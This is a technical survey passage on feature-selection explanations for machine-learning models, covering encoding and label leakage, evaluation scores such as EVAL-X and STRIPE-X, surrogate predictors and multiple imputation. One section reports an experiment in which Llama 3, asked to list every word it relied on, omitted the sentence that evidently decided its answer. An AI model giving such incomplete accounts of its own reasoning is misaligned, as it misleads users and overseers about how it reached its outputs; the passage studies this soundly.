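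The main example uses three fair coin flips, x1, x2 and x3. If x3 is 1, the label equals x1 with probability 0.9, and if x3 is 0, it equals x2 with probability 0.9. A selector shows x1 when x3 is 1, and x2 otherwise. Suppose it shows that x1 is 1. That value alone makes the probability of label 1 equal to 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if x3 is 1) and 0.5 (if x3 is 0). But the selector shows x1 only when x3 is 1, so the true probability is 0.9, and the explanation is therefore encoding. If the selector also showed x3, the visible values would determine the selection, so its choice would add no information about the label.

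This definition is less strict than the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues. Suppose a column of pure noise decides whether the selector shows x1 or x2. The selection then reveals something about a hidden value, which counts as feature leakage, but nothing about the label, so Puli and colleagues do not count it as encoding. Their definition seems closer to what should worry a user, but the stricter condition is easier to guarantee because a designer can meet it without knowing how the features relate to the label.

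An explanation can encode even without a jointly trained selector. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model, which weights the parts of its input before combining them, and show that it can fit its data perfectly. An explanation consisting of the most heavily weighted part still encodes, because the weights depend on a control-flow feature that the explanation leaves out.

### Why existing tests reward encoding

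ROAR gives its best score when a retrained network can no longer predict the label from what remains. In the coin example, hiding only the feature that the selector shows achieves this, because the other two features can't predict the label without it. ROAR therefore rates the encoding explanation as highly as one that includes x3. Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, a test for text that they describe as deleting the selected features instead of masking them.

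EVAL-X does better by measuring the average log-probability of the label given the selected values, ignoring why the selector chose them. Puli and colleagues prove that an encoding explanation cannot reach the highest possible EVAL-X score, since that requires the selected values to predict the label as well as the full input does. But if the selector is allowed to keep only one feature, there may be no explanation that reaches that score, and an encoding explanation can then score higher than the others.

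Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the average information that E_v adds about the label once the selected values are known (the conditional mutual information). It is zero for a non-encoding explanation. The table shows both scores for the coin example, with α = 20, as in their experiments.

| Features shown | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
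|---|---|---|---|
| x3, with x1 or x2 as appropriate | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| x1 or x2 as appropriate, without x3 | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always x1 | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always x3 | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Guessing without information scores −0.69 for a label with two equally likely values, and a non-encoding explanation cannot score lower. A STRIPE-X score below −0.69 is therefore a sign of encoding, if the models used to estimate it are accurate.

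A fixed α can miss weak encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough α exists for any encoding explanation, but the less the explanation encodes, the larger α must be. In the coin example, α = 20 is certain to push an explanation's score below −0.69 only if the selection adds more than about 0.018 nats of information. The encoding explanation in the table adds 0.10 nats, so α = 20 is large enough.

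STRIPE-X may also not give the right ranking. It ranks every non-encoding explanation above a strongly encoding one, even if the non-encoding explanation always shows the same column of noise. The encoding explanation in the table leaves out x3, but it shows the feature that the label mostly follows in each row, so many users would prefer it to noise. STRIPE-X seems better suited to detecting encoding than to choosing between explanations.

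REAL-X's selections leaked information about the label in a test by Puli and colleagues. They built images from four patches, where the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, cat or dog. They allowed REAL-X to select only one patch. For every image, it selected the animal picture that set the label and left out the colour. This doesn't contradict its perfect record with x11, because there it could select as many features as it needed. Here it couldn't select both the colour and the animal, and a leak-free selector would have had to select the same patch every time.

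### Encoding in a language model's explanations

Puli and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. They wrote short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either left the adjectives unchanged or told the reader to swap them, which made it a control-flow feature. The researchers asked the model to predict the reviewer's opinion of the film and list every word it had relied on.

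In one review, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", and the model's explanation listed only "hollow". When the second sentence was an instruction to swap the adjectives, the explanation listed only "resplendent". The model had evidently used the second sentence to choose the adjective, but the explanation didn't include that sentence. The same thing happened in more than 70% of the reviews, and the STRIPE-X score was −2.78, below the threshold of −0.69.

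The reviews followed a template that made a control-flow sentence decisive, so the 70% is not an estimate for ordinary text. But the experiment shows that asking a model to list everything it used is not enough to prevent encoding.

### Attributions that depend on the class

LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and many other methods explain one class at a time and give high scores to features that support that class. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues show that this can leak the label too. If a researcher asks for an explanation of the true label and keeps only the top features, the selection tends to leave out evidence against that label.

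In their example, a discharge summary states that the patient "denies chest pain". The full text might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. If the explanation leaves out "denies", the remaining words might imply 80%. When the patient does return, the shortened text seems to predict better than the full text.

Features chosen with access to the true label can provably predict it better than the full input does. A method that uses only the input cannot achieve this on average. Explaining the model's predicted class instead of the true label therefore removes the advantage, but the explanation can still make the predicted class look too likely for individual patients.

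The researchers tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge summaries. When the methods explained the true label, many of them selected subsets of features that scored higher than the full set, on all three datasets. Errors in the surrogate predictor that scored the selections could produce the same pattern. To estimate those errors, the researchers used two new versions of SHAP that use the probabilities of all classes and cannot leak the label on average. Selections from these versions also sometimes scored higher than the full set, but by less, so leakage probably accounts for most of the class-dependent methods' advantage over the full set.

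The case for the new versions is weaker when the older methods explain the predicted class. One of the new versions was clearly best on the retinal photographs. On the heart recordings, REAL-X, which also considers all classes, was almost level with Grad-CAM, a class-dependent method for image networks. On the discharge summaries, LIME was slightly ahead. Jethani and colleagues also consider class-dependent methods appropriate when the class is the same for every input, for example when chemists want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacterial growth.

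### Inflated scores on text benchmarks

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tried to raise the scores of text explanations without improving the explanations. They began with ERASER, a benchmark that measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both scores depend on how confident the model is when it receives only part of a text, and these partial texts are easy to tell apart from whole documents.

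The team trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a whole text, only the selected words, or only the leftover words. Their program returned the original model's prediction for a whole text. It reported complete confidence in the predicted label for the selected words and no confidence in it for the leftover words. The predictions and explanations for real texts stayed the same.

On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of one method's explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The detector improved the scores of even randomly chosen words. Their comprehensiveness and sufficiency added up to 0.77 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.37 for LIME without the detector. The trick requires control over the model, so it doesn't show that ordinary ERASER scores are inflated. But when the developer can also change the model, a higher score doesn't prove that an explanation is better.

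Hsia and colleagues then tested EVAL-X. The only thing they used from the model was its predicted label, and they selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, and with 100 words it almost matched the model's own 92.5%. A word like "excellent" is real evidence of a positive review, but the fault, as in the discharge summary, is that the selection leaves out words that point the other way.

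In a second version, the researchers searched each review for a single word that would make EVAL-X output the predicted label. With direct access to EVAL-X, this gives the same accuracy as the original model. Without access, they trained four copies of EVAL-X and used their votes instead. EVAL-X then reached 84.0% accuracy from one word per review, compared with 89.0% for the predictions that the words encoded.

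A high EVAL-X score is therefore weak evidence against encoding if the features were chosen to suit EVAL-X or a similar predictor. REAL-X chooses features this way by design, because its selector learns to pick ones that work well with a predictor of the same kind.

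## The case for a constant with a predictor trained on masks

REAL-X and EVAL-X hide features with a constant, as L2X and INVASE do, but their predictors learn from random masks instead of a selector's masks. The predictor learns from masked examples to predict the label from the remaining features, so the constant only has to mark a feature as hidden and doesn't have to be a plausible value.

Suppose the patient from the earlier example, with a glucose value of 1.5 and a hidden BMI, has a true label of 1 whenever the two values add up to more than 2. With a zero in place of the BMI, a predictor trained only on complete records outputs 0. The training data for a predictor trained on masked records includes many patients with similar glucose values and a zero in place of their BMI. About 69% of them have the label 1, so the predictor's best output is 0.69. Averaging over many conditional draws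 gives the same number, but requires drawing BMI values and knowing how BMI is distributed, which the predictor trained on masked records does not.

### The training objectives

Let m(x, r) be the input x with xi kept where ri is 1 and replaced by the constant where ri is 0. EVAL-X is a network q trained to maximise the average of log q(y | m(x, r)) over the training examples (x, y) and random masks r. Each ri is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

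REAL-X trains two networks with separate objectives:

- The predictor q maximises the average of log q(y | m(x, r)) over random masks r, exactly as in EVAL-X.
- The selector maximises the average of log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ·|s| over its own selections s, where |s| is the number of features kept and λ is the penalty for each one.

At each training step, Jethani and colleagues update the predictor on the random masks and the selector on its own selections. When they instead trained the predictor completely before starting on the selector, the AUROC values from EVAL-X on S1 to S3 changed by at most 0.004.

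They prove that the best possible predictor outputs the true distribution of the label given the visible features. The coin flips don't depend on x or y, so all 2^D masks are equally likely for every example, and the objective is an average of 2^D terms, one per mask. Each term is the average log-probability that the network gives to the correct label from the features that mask leaves visible, and the true conditional probabilities maximise it. For the patient above, an output of q scores 0.69·log q + 0.31·log(1 − q) on average. This is −0.62 at the true probability, q = 0.69, but −0.69 at q = 0.5 and −0.79 at q = 0.9. If the network's input shows which features are hidden, and the network is flexible enough to apply a different function to each mask, it can maximise all the terms at once.

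The coin flips also stop the predictor from learning a selector's code, such as a different pixel for each digit. In REAL-X's training, each mask is equally likely to accompany any digit, so it gives no evidence about the digit. L2X's predictor is trained on each mask only with the examples for which the selector chose it. Covert and colleagues class L2X and REAL-X together as surrogate methods, although the proof applies only to REAL-X's predictor. REAL-X's selections can still leak the label.

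### Imitating an existing model

EVAL-X is trained on the true labels, so it describes the data. To explain an existing model f, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, train a surrogate g to predict the model's output f(x) from the visible part of the input, x_S, by minimising the average of (f(x) − g(x_S))². The g with the smallest error gives the average output of f over all inputs that share the visible values, which conditional imputation also estimates. If f gives the true label probabilities, EVAL-X and this surrogate have the same optimum.

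Frye and colleagues compared the surrogate with marginal draws and with conditional draws from a generative model, a network that learns to produce plausible feature values. The table shows each method's mean squared error, which cannot reach zero because the visible features do not fully determine f(x).

| Dataset | Marginal draws | Conditional draws | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
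| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The drug data have only ten yes-or-no features, so the researchers could calculate the lowest possible error, 0.0436. The surrogate came within 0.0005 of it, while the conditional draws were 0.0100 above it. The surrogate has an advantage because it is trained to minimise this error, but the measure is sound, since only the correct conditional average minimises it. A stronger generative model than the one the researchers built in 2020 might narrow the gap.

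A surrogate also needs only one pass per query. Random draws are noisy. For the patient above, an average of ten predictions has a standard error of about 0.15, and 100 draws reduce it only to 0.05. In the experiments by Frye and colleagues, the surrogate needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations to reach the same precision. But researchers have to train a new surrogate for each model they explain, while they can reuse one generative model for every model trained on the same data.

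Text suits this approach well because many language models learn by predicting words hidden behind a mask symbol, which cannot be confused with a real word. Senetaire and colleagues describe an earlier text method that drops unselected words or replaces them with padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length. They point out that tables and images have no such value. Language models with a mask symbol still usually need further training to predict labels from heavily masked texts, because their original training hides only a small share of the words.

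### One network for every subset

The main objection is that a single network has to learn up to 2^D functions, which can differ even when the problem is simple. Suppose y = x1 + x2, where both features are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.6. With x2 hidden, the best prediction is 1.6·x1, because x1 also predicts x2. The weight of x1 must therefore change from 1 to 1.6 when x2 is hidden.

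*NeuMiss networks* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best predictor from incomplete data is complex even if the label is a linear function of the complete data. When a constant fills the gaps, this predictor consists of 2^D linear pieces, according to an earlier result cited in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021).

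Training on every mask is manageable for the 11 columns of S1. REAL-X's predictor goes through 10,000 rows 1,000 times, so it is trained on each of the 2,048 masks almost 5,000 times. For an MNIST picture of 784 pixels, it can be trained on only a tiny fraction of the masks. Small selections are also missing from its training, because coin flips leave 392 pixels visible on average and a selection of 78 is more than 22 standard deviations below that. Frye and colleagues avoid this second problem by drawing masks with the weights from the Shapley formula, which make every number of visible features from 0 to D − 1 equally likely.

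Counting masks overstates the difficulty, though, because similar subsets usually require similar predictions. In 2021 simulations, Le Morvan and colleagues deleted half the values in tables with 50 features. There were about 10^15 possible patterns of missing values and only 100,000 training rows, so when the deletions were random, hardly any pattern can have occurred twice. A network still came close to the best possible predictions when each gap was filled with its true conditional mean. Simpler fill values made learning harder, so the result is more encouraging for surrogates in general than for surrogates with a constant.

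### Almost any fill value permits an optimal predictor

*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) shows that replacing missing values with a constant before training can lead to optimal predictions, given enough data, if the fact that a value is missing carries no information. Random masks meet this condition by design. The paper also shows that a predictor designed for complete data can predict optimally through multiple imputation. Neither approach therefore has a theoretical advantage when data is unlimited.

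Le Morvan and colleagues extended the first result in 2021 to almost all smooth ways of filling gaps, whatever the reason for the missing values. Their proof is geometric. With three continuous features, for example, complete rows fill a three-dimensional space. Rows with one gap lie on a surface after filling, because the fill value is a function of the two visible features, and rows with two gaps lie on a curve. Surfaces for different missing features normally cross only along curves, which contain almost none of the rows. A flexible predictor can therefore almost always identify the missing feature from the completed row and apply the right function.

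An exception arises with two features if we replace a missing x2 with 2·x1 and a missing x1 with x2/2. Rows of both kinds then lie on the same line, so the predictor cannot distinguish them. Constants don't cause this problem for continuous features. If both constants are 0, rows with a missing x2 lie on one axis and rows with a missing x1 lie on the other, and the axes meet only at the origin.

### What the discontinuity result covers

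An optimal predictor may exist but be hard to learn. Senetaire and colleagues argue against surrogates with a constant, saying that the optimal predictor is discontinuous, meaning that its output jumps between almost identical inputs. They cite a proposition from Le Morvan and colleagues, but it concerns conditional-mean imputation. Le Morvan and colleagues' result about constants is the one about 2^D linear pieces.

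The proof nevertheless carries over to many constants. Suppose y = x1² + x2², with the same correlation of 0.6, and we hide x2 in a row where x1 = 1. The best prediction is 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 2, where 0.36 is the square of x2's conditional mean and 0.64 is its conditional variance. The predictor must output 2 when the constant replaces the hidden x2, but it must output x1² + x2² when x2 is observed and happens to equal the constant.

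| Value in place of x2 | Correct output if x2 is hidden | Correct output if the value is real |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean, 0.6 | 2 | 1.36 |
| Constant, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Constant, −10 | 2 | 101, but such rows practically never occur |
| Corrected value, 1 | 2 | 2 |

If complete rows occur everywhere, a continuous predictor has to follow the formula x1² + x2² everywhere, including at the fill value, where that formula gives the wrong answer for hidden features. This argument doesn't require the fill value to be a conditional mean, so it applies equally to a constant of 0, for which the jump in this row is even larger. It matters little in practice for a constant of −10, because the network can change its output gradually across the empty region between the real data and the constant. So the claim by Senetaire and colleagues is right about zero, the constant that REAL-X used, but not about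 every constant, and they cite the wrong result to support it.

The last row of the table shows a value chosen so that the original formula gives the right prediction. This value is neither the mean of x2 nor its most likely value, so the best fill value for prediction isn't always the most realistic one. Le Morvan and colleagues show that such corrected values can be discontinuous, and propose learning the fill values and the predictor together.

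Discontinuity also doesn't mean that a network will predict badly. In the paper's simulations, the networks that came close to optimal were continuous functions of rows filled with conditional means, which is the case the proposition covers.

### Inside or outside the range of the data

Jethani and colleagues specify a mask value that no feature can take. Senetaire and colleagues point out that the experiments with REAL-X used zero, which is well inside the range of the features in S1 to S3. They warn that such a constant can distort predictions, citing Ipsen, Mattei and Frellsen (2022), in *How to deal with missing data in supervised deep learning?*

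One of the artificial datasets in that work has two features, and class 1 has a probability of 2/3 whenever one particular feature is missing. The best single fill values, which are conditional means, all lie in the region of class 0. To output 2/3 there, a network has to raise the probability of class 1 along a strip through the region, which distorts its predictions for nearby complete rows. Two sigmoid (S-shaped) units can separate the classes in complete data, but the filled-in data require four. Since the fill values are conditional means, the distortion is not specific to constants.

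A flexible network can confine the distortion to a narrow strip. On this dataset, test accuracy was 80% with zeros and 81% with either a constant learned during training or multiple draws. Ipsen and colleagues found larger differences with photographs of house numbers. They trained convolutional networks on 32 by 32 pixel images with only a 20 by 20 square visible, then tested them on similarly masked images and on complete ones.

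| Content of the gaps in training | 4 layers, partial images | 8 layers, partial images | 8 layers, complete images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple draws | 82.6% | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| One realistic value | 82.3% | 87.5% | 92.1% |
| Zero | 81.6% | 88.2% | 90.6% |
| Learned constant | 81.4% | 88.0% | 89.5% |

On partial images, which are what a surrogate has to handle, the larger network did as well with constants as with multiple draws. The four-layer figures come from a single run, so their small differences are weak evidence. On complete images, the networks trained with constants did worse, and most of the benefit of multiple draws came from using realistic values rather than from drawing more than once. The worse results on complete images matter for REAL-X, because its predictor is also the surrogate. When researchers train a separate surrogate for an existing model, any distortion in the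 surrogate leaves that model unchanged. They can also mask each row differently at every training step, whereas a row with truly missing values always has the same gaps.

Zero causes a more serious problem when it is a common real value. About 81% of the pixels in an MNIST picture are black. If black is stored as zero, a hidden pixel and a visible black one give the predictor the same input. A selector therefore gains nothing by keeping the black gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The theorem on fill values does not apply here because it assumes continuous features.

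These arguments support using a constant outside the range, but Senetaire and colleagues found that REAL-X's type of surrogate did worse with such constants on S3. A likely reason is that large constants dominate the sums in the network's first layer and make training harder. If so, the problem is using one number both to replace a masked value and to show that it is masked.

A common remedy is to give the network the mask as a second set of inputs, with a 1 for each visible feature and a 0 for each hidden one. The filler can then stay at zero, because the mask distinguishes a hidden BMI from an average one. In a jointly trained method this would make the selector's code even easier to read, but a predictor trained on random masks has no code to learn.

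## The case for multiple imputation

A surrogate has to learn what to predict when a constant marks a feature as hidden. With multiple imputation, the predictor receives only complete inputs, because an imputer replaces hidden features with plausible values. The method comes from survey statistics, where it fills in unanswered questions, and the original reason for drawing several values applies only partly to explanations.

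### Rubin's argument

*2.1 Historic overview*, a section of Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data, traces multiple imputation to missing income figures in a US household survey. The Census Bureau was filling each gap with a single value. In 1977 Fritz Scheuren, who was working with the data, noticed that this made it impossible to calculate the uncertainty of the results properly, and asked the statistician Donald Rubin what to do instead. Rubin proposed filling the gaps several times, with different values each time, to produce several completed datasets.

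Rubin objected to filling in a single value because even a good model of incomes cannot be used to determine exactly what a particular person earns. The analysis then treats a guess as if it were an observed value. *Basic ideas of multiple imputation for nonresponse* (Rubin, 1986) describes replacing each missing value with a list of possible values that reflects the uncertainty. Analysts then repeat their calculation on each completed dataset. The 1977 report suggested that about five values would be enough.

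Pan, Wei and He give the standard formula for the total variance of a result, T = U + (1 + 1/m)·B. Here m is the number of completed datasets, U is the average variance within each one, and B is the variance between their results. Suppose five completed datasets give average incomes of 49, 50, 51, 52 and 53 thousand dollars, and U is 4. Then B is 2.5 and T is 7, so the standard error is about 2,600 dollars. An analyst with only one completed dataset could not estimate B and would report a standard error of 2,000 dollars.

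When we explain a prediction, we withhold a value we know, such as a patient's BMI, to see what the model predicts without it. We also usually want the average prediction, not its variance. We still need several draws of the withheld value, mainly because a model's average prediction can be very different from its prediction for an average input.

### Averaging over the possible values

For Senetaire and colleagues, a predictor does not see a feature if we average its predictions over the values the feature could have had, given the visible ones. If x_z is the visible part of the input and x_h the hidden part, the formula is:

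p(y | x_z) = ∫ p(y | x_z, x_h) · p(x_h | x_z) dx_h

The first factor in the integral is the ordinary prediction for a complete input. The second is the probability of the hidden values among inputs with the same visible values. The mean prediction over several draws of x_h approximates the integral, which is 0.69 for the patient with a hidden BMI.

Filling in hidden features with a single value can work badly, as the function f_B from S1 shows. Where f_B applies, label 1 has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(s − 4)), where s = x3² + x4² + x5² + x6². In a row where all four features equal 0.5, s is 1 and the probability is 0.95. Now we hide all four features and use the true formula as the predictor.

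| Substitute for x3 to x6 | Probability of label 1 | Drop from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, the mean of each feature | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| Average over many draws | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Filling in zeros makes the features seem to have almost no effect, although they determine the probability completely. Zero is the average of each feature, but a row with four zeros is far from typical, because its s is 0 and the average s is 4. No row has a higher probability of label 1. Covert and colleagues point out that filling in the mean gives the right average if the features are independent and the model is linear. The features here are independent, so the whole error comes from the squares and the exponential function.

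This example is evidence against imputing a constant only if the predictor has not learned to interpret that constant. A good surrogate would output 0.56 for the same four zeros, whereas the average of Rubin's five draws would have a standard error of 0.16.

### What makes conditional draws special

The formula uses conditional draws, and Covert and colleagues give a theoretical reason for preferring them. They treat F(x, z), the prediction from a subset of features, as a probability estimate. They call F consistent with a distribution of the inputs if its estimates for different subsets obey Bayes' rule and the rule that probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up.

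They prove that for any model f and any input distribution, only one F is consistent and agrees with f when every feature is visible. This F averages f over the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. The possible values of the hidden features are separate cases, and label 1 can occur in each, so its overall probability must be the sum of its probabilities in each case, weighted by how probable that case is given the visible features.

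We can check each imputation method on the patients with correlated glucose and BMI. About 13% of them have values that add up to more than 2, so the prediction with both features hidden should be 0.13. If we reveal each patient's glucose and average the predictions over all patients, we should get 0.13 again. Conditional draws give 0.13 in both cases. Marginal draws give 0.13 when both features are hidden, but an average of only 0.08 when glucose is visible. Filling in zeros gives 0 and 0.02.

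Consistency doesn't make the predictions correct. Replacing features with a constant is also consistent with an imaginary population in which everyone has that value. Drawing each feature separately from its own distribution is consistent with a population in which the features are independent.

The link to information theory holds only if the draws follow the real distribution and f gives the true label probabilities. F(x, z) is then the true probability of the label given the visible features. Its logarithm is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information between the label and those features, which measures how much less surprising they make the label. For the patient with a glucose value of 1.5, revealing glucose raises the probability of diabetes from 0.13 to 0.69, a gain of 1.66 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Revealing BMI as well raises it to 1, a further gain of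 0.37 nats. With marginal draws, the gain from glucose would be only 0.85 nats, because these draws don't reflect its correlation with BMI.

Averaging over the whole dataset gives the ordinary mutual information between the label and the visible features. Under the same assumptions, L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all measure how far the label's distribution given the selected features is from its distribution given the full input.

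Real models only approximate the true probabilities, so these interpretations are approximate too. The theorem also supports using the conditional average as a target, and a surrogate trained on random masks can estimate that average without drawing imputations.

Covert and colleagues also seek support from norm theory in psychology, which holds that people judge what is normal by recalling or imagining similar cases in which some facts stay fixed and others vary. When people imagine how a bad event could have been avoided, they tend to replace its surprising details with more likely ones. Conditional draws similarly favour likely alternatives. This similarity might make the explanations more natural to read, but it is not evidence that they describe a model accurately.

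### LEX: the selection as a hidden variable

LEX stands for "latent variable as explanation". A latent variable is one that a statistical model includes but the data do not record, and in LEX it is the selection z. The dataset contains inputs and labels but no list of the features that mattered, so the model has to infer z from how well different selections predict the labels. It makes a prediction in three steps:

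1. The selector reads the whole input x and outputs a probability for each selection, p(z | x). The method draws z from these probabilities.
2. The imputer replaces the features that z hides with values drawn from a distribution that depends on the visible ones. This gives a completed input x̃.
3. The predictor outputs label probabilities p(y | x̃).

The whole model's prediction is the average over both kinds of draw. For example, if the selector chooses selection A with probability 0.7 and B with 0.3, and the correct label has probability 0.9 under A and 0.4 under B, the model gives that label a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

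Training looks for the selector and predictor that make the observed labels most probable. For training examples (x_n, y_n), it maximises

Σ_n log E_z E_x̃ [ p(y_n | x̃) ]

where E_z and E_x̃ are averages over selections and completed inputs. The selector could do well by keeping every feature, which would explain nothing, so LEX needs a limit on the selection.

One option is to subtract a penalty, λ·E_z[R(z)], for each example, where R(z) grows with every added feature and λ sets the penalty's strength. If R counts features and λ is 0.1, a feature is worth keeping only if it raises the log-probability of the label by more than 0.1 on average. The other option, which Senetaire and colleagues mostly use, is to fix the selection rate with a distribution that always selects exactly k features.

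### Earlier methods as special cases

LEX has interchangeable parts, and Senetaire and colleagues show that certain choices of parts reproduce four earlier methods. One is rationale selection, a 2016 method by Lei and colleagues that selects words from a text.

| Method | How it limits the selection | What replaces hidden features | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Exactly k features | Zero | An existing model's output |
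| INVASE | Penalty for each feature | Zero | The true labels |
| REAL-X | Penalty for each feature | Zero, with a predictor trained on random masks | Either |
| Rationale selection | Penalties for each word and for each break | Nothing, or a padding value | The true labels |

The penalty for breaks counts the pairs of neighbouring words in which only one is selected, so it penalises a phrase less than the same number of scattered words. The table lists INVASE under true labels because the derivation uses them, although Senetaire and colleagues elsewhere class it as a method for explaining an existing model.

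The match is not exact, because these methods average the logarithm of the predicted probability over selections, whereas LEX takes the logarithm of the average. By Jensen's inequality, the first quantity is never larger than the second, so the earlier methods maximise a lower bound on the LEX likelihood. REAL-X, however, trains its predictor on a separate objective, so only its selector maximises such a bound, with the predictor treated as fixed.

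The common form lets researchers change the imputer while holding everything else fixed, which they could not do by comparing the original programs. But it gives no reason to prefer one imputer over another. A selector that encodes the digit in the position of a single pixel makes the labels very probable, so it scores well under maximum likelihood. Only the imputer or the way the predictor is trained can protect against such encoding.

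### Explaining a model or training a new one

LEX can explain an existing model or be part of a new one. Senetaire and colleagues distinguish four cases by whether the predictor is trained with the selector and by what it should predict.

| Regime | Predictor | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Free in-situ | Trained with the selector | True labels |
| Fixed in-situ | Trained beforehand, then fixed | True labels |
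| Self post-hoc | The existing model, fixed | That model's own output on the full input |
| Surrogate post-hoc | Trained with the selector | An existing model's output |

A bank that wants to explain its current credit model would use one of the post-hoc regimes. Multiple imputation suits the self post-hoc regime particularly well, because the credit model can process the completed inputs without being changed. If the bank filled in the missing values with a constant instead, it would have to either give the model inputs it was never trained on or train a surrogate, whose errors would affect the explanation.

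A hospital building a new diagnostic tool could use an in-situ regime and make the diagnosis from the selected features. In the fixed version of this regime, the resulting map describes the whole system of selector, imputer and predictor. Senetaire and colleagues warn that it does not explain how the predictor alone works.

### Training through discrete selections

The likelihood is hard to maximise because it contains an average inside a logarithm. Even with 11 features, there are 2,048 selections to average over. Senetaire and colleagues use an importance-weighted bound, which draws L selections, averages the L predicted probabilities and then takes the logarithm of that average.

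In the example with selections A and B, the exact value is log 0.75 = −0.288. Drawing one selection per estimate gives an average of 0.7·log 0.9 + 0.3·log 0.4 = −0.349, the kind of bound the earlier methods use. The average rises to −0.315 with two selections per estimate and to −0.293 with ten. With L selections, the gap from the exact value shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/L.

The experiments used ten selections per input and one imputation for each selection, so "multiple" imputation during training means ten completed inputs, each with its own selection and filled-in values. One imputation per selection is enough in principle, because the average over these pairs still approaches the right value as the number of pairs grows.

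A second difficulty is that selections are discrete. Training a network requires knowing how a small change in its weights would affect the result. But raising a feature's probability from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the drawn selection unchanged, so there is no effect to measure. Researchers use three main ways around this:

- REINFORCE multiplies the score of each drawn selection by a term showing how the weights affect that selection's probability. It is right on average but very noisy. INVASE uses a version of it.
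- Gumbel-softmax temporarily allows values between 0 and 1, so that small changes have an effect. It is less noisy but slightly biased. L2X uses it.
- REBAR uses the second method to cancel much of the noise in the first without adding bias. REAL-X and LEX use it.

To see the noise in a case with one feature, suppose the selector keeps the feature with probability 0.6, and the log-probability of the label is −0.2 when it is kept and −0.9 when it is hidden. The expected log-probability rises at a rate of 0.7 as the probability of keeping the feature increases. REINFORCE estimates this rate as −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 after a draw that keeps the feature and 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 after one that hides it. The average is correct, but the estimate has the wrong sign 60% of the time. Subtracting −0.5 from both log-probabilities first gives estimates of 0.5 and 1.0, which also average 0.7 but vary much less. REBAR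 uses the same principle but subtracts a better quantity.

Random draws add a complication, because an imputer requires each feature to be marked as either visible or hidden, and a value of 0.6 is neither. LEX therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which rounds the selection to zeros and ones to make the prediction but calculates the effect of small changes as if it had not rounded.

*Hide&Seek*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, uses a selector that gives each feature a weight m between 0 and 1 instead of making a discrete selection. The predictor receives m·x + (1 − m)·x̂, where x̂ is a random draw from the feature's marginal distribution. The penalty on the weights starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, so that the predictor learns to use the features before the penalty pushes their weights down. A weight above 0.5 counts as a selection.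 But at a weight of 0.4, the mixture has a correlation of 0.55 with x if x and x̂ are both standard normal, so a feature that counts as hidden can still influence the prediction.

### Where the draws come from

The true conditional distribution is known for S1 to S3 but not for images, so Senetaire and colleagues try several approximations.

| Imputer | How it fills the hidden features |
|---|---|
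| Gaussian mixture | Chooses a cluster that suits the visible features, then draws each hidden value from that cluster's normal distribution |
| Mixture of logistics | Does the same with a distribution designed for whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 |
| Means of either mixture | Chooses a cluster in the same way, then fills in its average values |
| Gaussian mixture with dataset | Chooses a cluster, then copies the hidden values from a real example typical of it |
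| K-means with dataset | Finds the cluster closest to the visible features, then copies from a random member |
| VAEAC | Uses a neural network trained to complete inputs with any combination of gaps |
| Marginal | Copies the hidden values from a random example, ignoring the visible ones |

A mixture describes the data as several overlapping clusters. Suppose three quarters of patients belong to a healthy cluster in which glucose and BMI both average −0.5, and the rest belong to a cluster in which both average 1.5. Within each cluster the features are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. If a patient's glucose is 1.5, the patient has a 71% chance of belonging to the second cluster, so the imputer draws most BMI values from that cluster, where BMI averages 1.5. The visible glucose value affects the draw only through the choice of cluster.

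The formula Senetaire and colleagues published for this choice leaves out the cluster sizes. It would give 88% in this example, so anyone reimplementing the method should include the cluster sizes unless the clusters are equally common.

Using cluster means gives smoother values but removes the variation within a cluster. Pixels copied from a real example fit together because they come from one picture, but they may not fit the visible pixels. VAEAC (variational autoencoder with arbitrary conditioning) first draws a compact code based on the visible features, then generates the hidden values from the code and those features. Different codes give different completions, such as a face with an open or closed mouth. Senetaire and colleagues used it only for CelebA Smile, where a version already trained on the same photographs was available.

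Survey statisticians learned early that the choice of imputer can undermine multiple imputation. In 1992 Robert Fay constructed cases in which the method systematically understated the relationship between variables. Xiao-Li Meng later traced the problem to imputers that omitted relationships the analysis depended on. A similar problem arises when an imputer treats neighbouring pixels as independent but the predictor relies on continuous strokes.

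### Whether random draws prevent encoding

Senetaire and colleagues argue that multiple imputation reduces encoding, and *Hide&Seek* makes a stronger claim. Random draws prevent the simplest codes from working, such as selecting a different pixel for each digit, because the selected pixel no longer stands out when realistic values replace the hidden ones.

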